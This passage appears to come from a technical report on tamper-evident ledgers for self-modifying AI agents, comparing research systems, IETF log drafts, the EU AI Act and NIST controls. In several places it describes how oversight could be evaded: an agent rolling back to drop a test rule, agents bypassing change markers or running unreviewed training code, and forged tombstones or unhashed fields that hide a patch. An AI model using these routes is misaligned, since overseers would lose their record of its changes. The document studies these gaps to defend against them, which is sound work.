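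The gate is a harder case. An old agent may not work with a newer gate, for instance because the gate's tests expect a file that the old agent lacks. Burke and colleagues make a similar point about software releases, whose parts must be rolled back together. But the newer gate may contain a repair. Suppose that after entry 5 the operator changed the gate to block edits to any library that score.py loads. Restoring the old gate along with the old agent would allow such edits again.

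The safer course is to keep the current gate and, if it doesn't fit the restored agent, refuse further patches until someone fixes the mismatch. Meanwhile, the agent can keep working without changing itself. If the gate's update was the mistake, the operator can restore an earlier gate as a separate decision, with its own ledger entry and a person's approval.

A rollback should also have to pass the current gate, because it is a change to the agent like any other. Restoring the state after entry 0, for example, would remove the rule to rerun the tests. An agent that couldn't get the gate to delete that rule might get the same result by requesting an older version. In an emergency, the operator can pause the agent while the gate checks the older version.

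An authorised person can still order a harmful rollback. REBOUND's log would record it but not prevent it. Burke and colleagues suggest requiring two of three people to approve the most destructive commands. After a rollback, ANNEAL requires a person's approval for patches that score below 0.6 instead of 0.5, and the threshold gradually returns to 0.5 over the next 50 tasks.

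## Existing systems, draft standards and legal duties

Most of the parts of a tamper-evident ledger of self-modifications already exist, but in separate products. Systems with self-modifying agents usually keep old versions and offer some form of rollback. Tools that log agents' actions usually chain or sign their records, but have few fields for changes to the agent itself.

### Systems in which agents change themselves

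Two research systems whose papers share a first author, Wentao Zhang, manage an agent's changes to itself in detail. *Autogenesis* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) proposes a common procedure for changing an agent's prompts, tools, memory and other parts. *AgentEvolver* (Zhang, Yang et al., 2026) describes a system that develops new capabilities while it works on a task. This is a different system from the 2025 AgentEvolver. Ouroboros is an open-source coding agent that rewrites its own source code. Capability Evolver is an open-source program that searches an agent's logs for problems and writes prompts for fixing them.

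The next table compares these four with five systems from earlier sections. "Unknown" means there is no clear evidence either way. The entries come from the developers' own descriptions, except those for Ouroboros, which come from another developer's blog post, *Ouroboros and the Self-Developing Agent*.

| System | Versioned changes | Blocked changes kept | Hash chaining | Outside anchor | Rollback |
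|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autogenesis | Yes | Partly | Unknown | Unknown | Specified, not tested |
| AgentEvolver | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |
| Ouroboros | Yes | Yes, with reasons | Through Git | Unknown | Yes |
| Capability Evolver | Partly | Unknown | Separate digests, links unknown | Unknown | Yes |
| Self-Healing Harness | Unknown | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Described as reversible |
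| SkillOpt | Unknown | Recent ones | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Earlier agents kept |
| ANNEAL | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |
| L3M | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |

No system in the table clearly has all five features. Ouroboros comes closest. It lacks an anchor, but its operator could easily add one by sending the latest Git commit identifier to a witness after every decision. The rollback system REBOUND protects its records better than any of these, but Burke and colleagues tested it on ordinary software releases, not on an agent that changes itself.

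### Autogenesis

Autogenesis treats prompts, agents, tools, environments and memory policies as separate resources. Each has a record with its name, version, code and settings, and a marker that shows whether the system may change the resource. An optimiser diagnoses a failure, chooses a resource, drafts a new version and has it evaluated. If the draft passes, the optimiser commits it. Until then, the version in use must not change.

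If a draft fails, the system uses its evaluation to inform later proposals. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues describe a history of accepted versions and decisions linked to the agent's traces, but they do not say that the system keeps the text of rejected drafts. An auditor might therefore learn that the system rejected a change but be unable to read the change itself.

The history is also easier to lose than a ledger's. Taking a prompt out of use preserves its old versions, but a clean-up command deletes them. The procedure for restoring an old version assumes that the version store is trustworthy and that every change went through the system. All the worked examples are accepted changes, so they don't show whether restoration works after a bad change.

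In one of those examples, the system needed an agent that could add up spreadsheet data in a way an auditor could follow. The built-in agent was frozen, so the system created a new one instead. A ledger that recorded only edits to existing files would have missed this change, so it should also record the creation of new parts. The markers restrict only changes made through the system's own managers. They aren't file permissions, so an agent with command-line access might get around them.

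### AgentEvolver

AgentEvolver covers eight kinds of component, including skills, workflows and connectors to outside services. Its archive stores the exact bytes of each version and rejects different content submitted under an existing version number. A new component must first pass a check that it loads and has the right structure. It then goes through functional tests before the agent decides whether to keep it. The system appends each decision to a history that also retains failed candidates, which is why it gets a "yes" for blocked changes.

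That "yes" needs two qualifications. First, a candidate may become active before its functional tests run, so it may have influenced the agent even if it is later rejected. Second, the agent that proposes a change also chooses the tests and judges the results. The system checks that the cited tool calls took place, that they involved the right version and that every reported case passed. It doesn't check whether the tests were adequate, so the gate relies heavily on the agent's own judgment.

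The system also has a separate log of model requests, actions and results. By default, the agent continues working if this log fails, although the system can report the problem. In stricter modes, the system stops before a model request or a potentially state-changing operation if it can't store the required record. An operator who wants a complete log would need one of the stricter modes and would have to accept these interruptions.

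In one project, a game website called ARKBOUND, the agent registered a new version of a specialist agent with a revised prompt, but the revision had no effect on the running specialist. The agent rolled the candidate back and later kept a corrected version. Similarly, committing a new version in Autogenesis doesn't automatically switch processes that are already running. In both systems, a log entry may list version 2 as approved while a session still uses version 1. A state digest would have to cover what each process has loaded as well as what is on disk.

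Zhang, Yang and colleagues report that their system solved 600 of 731 programming tasks with self-modification on and 578 with it off. The raw results for individual tasks were unavailable for their analysis, so nobody can trace the difference to particular changes in the system's history.

### Ouroboros and Capability Evolver

According to the blog post, Ouroboros has completed hundreds of cycles of self-modification since February 2026. The agent commits each proposed change to a separate Git branch, and a panel of other model instances, including models from different companies, then reviews it. Approved changes become part of the running agent. If the panel rejects a change, it records its objections and reasons. The repository therefore contains the exact proposal before anyone decides on it, as a ledger requires.

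Git also supplies a hash chain, because each commit's identifier is a digest that covers the files, the message and the previous commit's identifier. An auditor needs an identifier obtained earlier to detect a rewritten history or a deleted branch of rejected proposals. The blog post doesn't establish whether the panel's objections are stored in Git, so the record of blocked changes may not be hash-chained.

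Capability Evolver records changes as events in a text file. It gives each of its reusable recipes for change a SHA-256 digest, which it checks when it receives a recipe from another machine. The digests are separate from one another, so they don't reveal a missing event. The project's changelog mentions a rollback function but doesn't describe it.

As a safety limit, the program restricts how many files a change may touch, but since version 1.10.3 it has counted only code and configuration files, not logs, memory or the event file. Exempting files that change constantly is sensible, but it means the limit would not stop a change that also rewrote the history.

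### Three draft formats for agent logs

Several people have proposed common formats for agent logs through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit a proposal there as an individual Internet-Draft, which is not an adopted standard and expires after six months unless the author replaces it.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) is a draft marked "Standards Track", but that is only its intended status. *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026) proposes a smaller format that an auditor can check offline. *AIVS* (Stone, 2026) packs a whole session's log into one archive. Stone's draft dates from March 2026, so it will have expired in September unless he renewed it.

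| | Sharif | Sahu | Stone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 12, including the agent's identity and version, the action, its outcome and when the record was written | 7, including the kind of action, its parameters, whether it succeeded and a signature | 11, including the tool, its input and output, the cost and any error |
| What the chain covers | The whole previous record, in canonical JSON | The exact bytes of the previous line | Seven fields of each row |
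| Signature | Optional, on each record | Required, on each record | Optional, on the whole session |
| Denied actions | An outcome "denied", with optional reason codes | No field of their own, but the parameters can include a decision | No field |
| Change to the agent | A general "configuration_change" event | No field | No field |

Entry 4, the blocked edit to the scoring script, would fit Sharif's format fairly well. The gate could record a "decision" with the outcome "denied", a reason code, the patch's digest and a reference to the gate's policy. Sharif requires the recorder to write such a record before the action would have run, because a refusal logged afterwards is weak evidence that anything enforced it. But his fields for the state before and after belong to a different type of record. Both are optional free text, so two programs could follow the draft and still describe the same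 patch in incompatible ways.

His rule for deleting personal data causes a worse problem. When an operator has to erase a record, a "tombstone" replaces it, keeping the original time, identifier and type of action but always listing the outcome as "success". If somebody erased entry 4 under this rule, the ledger would no longer show that the gate had blocked anything. The tombstone also breaks the chain, but the checking program accepts the break because the tombstone includes the old record's digest. An operator could therefore use a false deletion request to hide an embarrassing refusal. Keeping the decision in the permanent part of the record, as Kodathala's gateway does, avoids this.

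Sharif and Stone start a new chain for every session, so an operator could discard a session without breaking any other chain. Sharif recommends storing a digest of each finished session elsewhere, and Stone lets each archive include the digest of the one before. A ledger of self-modifications needs one chain across all sessions, because a rule approved in one session may still be in force months later.

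Stone's chain has a more basic flaw. Each row's digest leaves out the tool's input, its output and any error message. It covers the row number, session, type of action, tool, cost, time and previous digest. If entry 4 records a call to a tool named "propose_patch", with the patch as the input, the operator could replace the patch with a harmless one, and both the chain and the signature would still verify. This contradicts Stone's statement that the chain exposes a change to any field. Each archive also includes its own checking program, so an auditor should use an independent copy.

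Sahu's format hashes each line exactly as it was written. This avoids disputes over canonical JSON, but reformatting the file breaks the chain. Operators can add fields, but the record's signature doesn't cover them. Only the digest in the next line covers them, so an extra field in the last record is unprotected. It would be safer to put the patch digest and the state digests among the parameters, which the signature covers. The required "success" field is too coarse to record a gate's decisions, because "false" could mean either that the gate refused a patch or that the installation crashed. Sahu states that the format can't reveal unrecorded actions or records cut from the end of the log, and leaves anchoring to those who have a place to anchor the log.

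### What an action logger would need

Sahu lists seven other drafts that define records of agent actions. One is a profile by Marques for Asqav, a general action logger. According to Sahu, it adapts signed receipts to regulators' needs and requires each record to be signed and linked to the previous one. Asqav therefore has stronger chaining than most of the self-modifying systems in the first table, and halo-record, which uses an outside witness, has stronger anchoring than they do.

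Even with both advantages, an action log would need the fields shown for entry 4 to serve as a ledger of self-modifications, chiefly the exact patch, the state digests, and the gate's version and reason. It would also need separate record types for installation outcomes and rollbacks.

Most of this requires only agreement on fields, which an existing logger could record without new cryptography. Logging the proposals is harder, because an action logger attached to the agent's tools may capture only the patches that arrive as tool calls.

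### The EU AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation 2024/1689, requires logging for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. A coding agent isn't high-risk merely because it can change itself.

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must technically allow the automatic recording of events over its lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to three purposes:

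- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a "substantial modification"
- helping the provider monitor the system after its sale
- helping the organisation that uses the system monitor its operation

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change after a system's release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. Such a change requires a new assessment. A customer who makes one can become the system's provider under Article 25, with all of a provider's duties. For systems that continue to learn after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not require a new assessment under Article 43.

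These rules give the ledger a legal use. A provider might declare in advance that its agent may add parsing tools and rules about testing, but may not change how it makes decisions about people. The ledger would then show whether each approved patch stayed within those limits. A blocked patch can't be a substantial modification, because it never took effect. A record of it could still help identify a situation that may lead to one, particularly if the agent keeps proposing the same change. But Article 12 doesn't mention blocked patches, so a provider could argue that it has no duty to record them.

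Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 places the same duty on organisations that use the systems. Six months is too short for a ledger of self-modifications, since deleting an eight-month-old entry could remove the only explanation of a rule that still governs the agent. Article 18 helps with accepted changes because it requires providers to keep the technical documentation for ten years, and Annex IV requires that documentation to describe relevant changes the provider made during the system's life.

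These duties were to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

Developers should read the Act itself before relying on a log format described as compliant. Sharif's draft of 19 August gives an outdated starting date of August 2026. It also wrongly places the six-month period in Article 12 and cites a duty to follow recognised standards, which the adopted article does not contain. Its compliance checklist presents as general requirements several fields that Article 12 requires only for remote biometric identification, such as the database against which the system checked its input.

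### NIST's security controls

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of security controls, *SP 800-53*. Federal agencies must apply it to their information systems, while most other organisations use it voluntarily. NIST assigns controls to low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, where impact is the harm a security failure could cause.

Control CM-3, for moderate- and high-impact systems, comes closer than the AI Act to requiring a record of blocked changes. An organisation must decide which types of change to control, review each proposed change of those types, approve or disapprove it, and document the decision. It must also retain records of the changes for a period it chooses. For high-impact systems, an enhancement also requires that proposed changes be documented automatically and not take effect before approval. But because the organisation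 chooses which types to control, one that controls changes to an agent's code but not to its memory would have no duty under CM-3 to document a refused memory edit.

AU-9 requires organisations to protect audit records and logging tools from unauthorised access, modification and deletion, and to alert designated staff when they detect any of these. High-impact systems must also store copies on a physically separate system and use cryptography to protect the records' integrity. These measures target intruders and staff who exceed their authority. If the operator's management authorises a deletion, AU-9 offers an outside auditor little protection.

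Neither the AI Act nor these controls require a hash chain. Article 12 doesn't mention cryptography. The AU-9 enhancement requires cryptography, but an organisation could comply by signing each record separately. Sahu adds that ISO/IEC 24970, a final-draft standard for AI system logging, doesn't prescribe an interoperable record format with integrity properties. All three drafts in the comparison require chaining, but following them is voluntary.

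### What the frontier laboratories publish

No frontier laboratory appears to have published how it logs changes that agents make to their own harness or training code. The closest published material is about products. Anthropic has described the session log of its hosted agents, but that log records actions rather than changes of this kind. *Ouroboros and the Self-Developing Agent* reports that OpenAI's Codex CLI is designed so that it can't modify its own core program. Plugins can extend it, but they can't alter its approval policy or bypass its sandbox. This restriction reduces what a ledger would have to record, although the ledger should still include changes to instructions and plugins.

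The laboratories may keep suitable records privately. Ordinary version control stores every accepted change to training code, and a code-review system can keep the rejected ones along with the reviewers' comments. But these systems record a change only when somebody submits it. If an agent edits the training code in its own working copy and starts a run from there, the run may use code that no reviewer saw. Recording a digest of the code at the start of each training run would expose any difference from the reviewed code, just as a state digest exposes changes to an agent's files.
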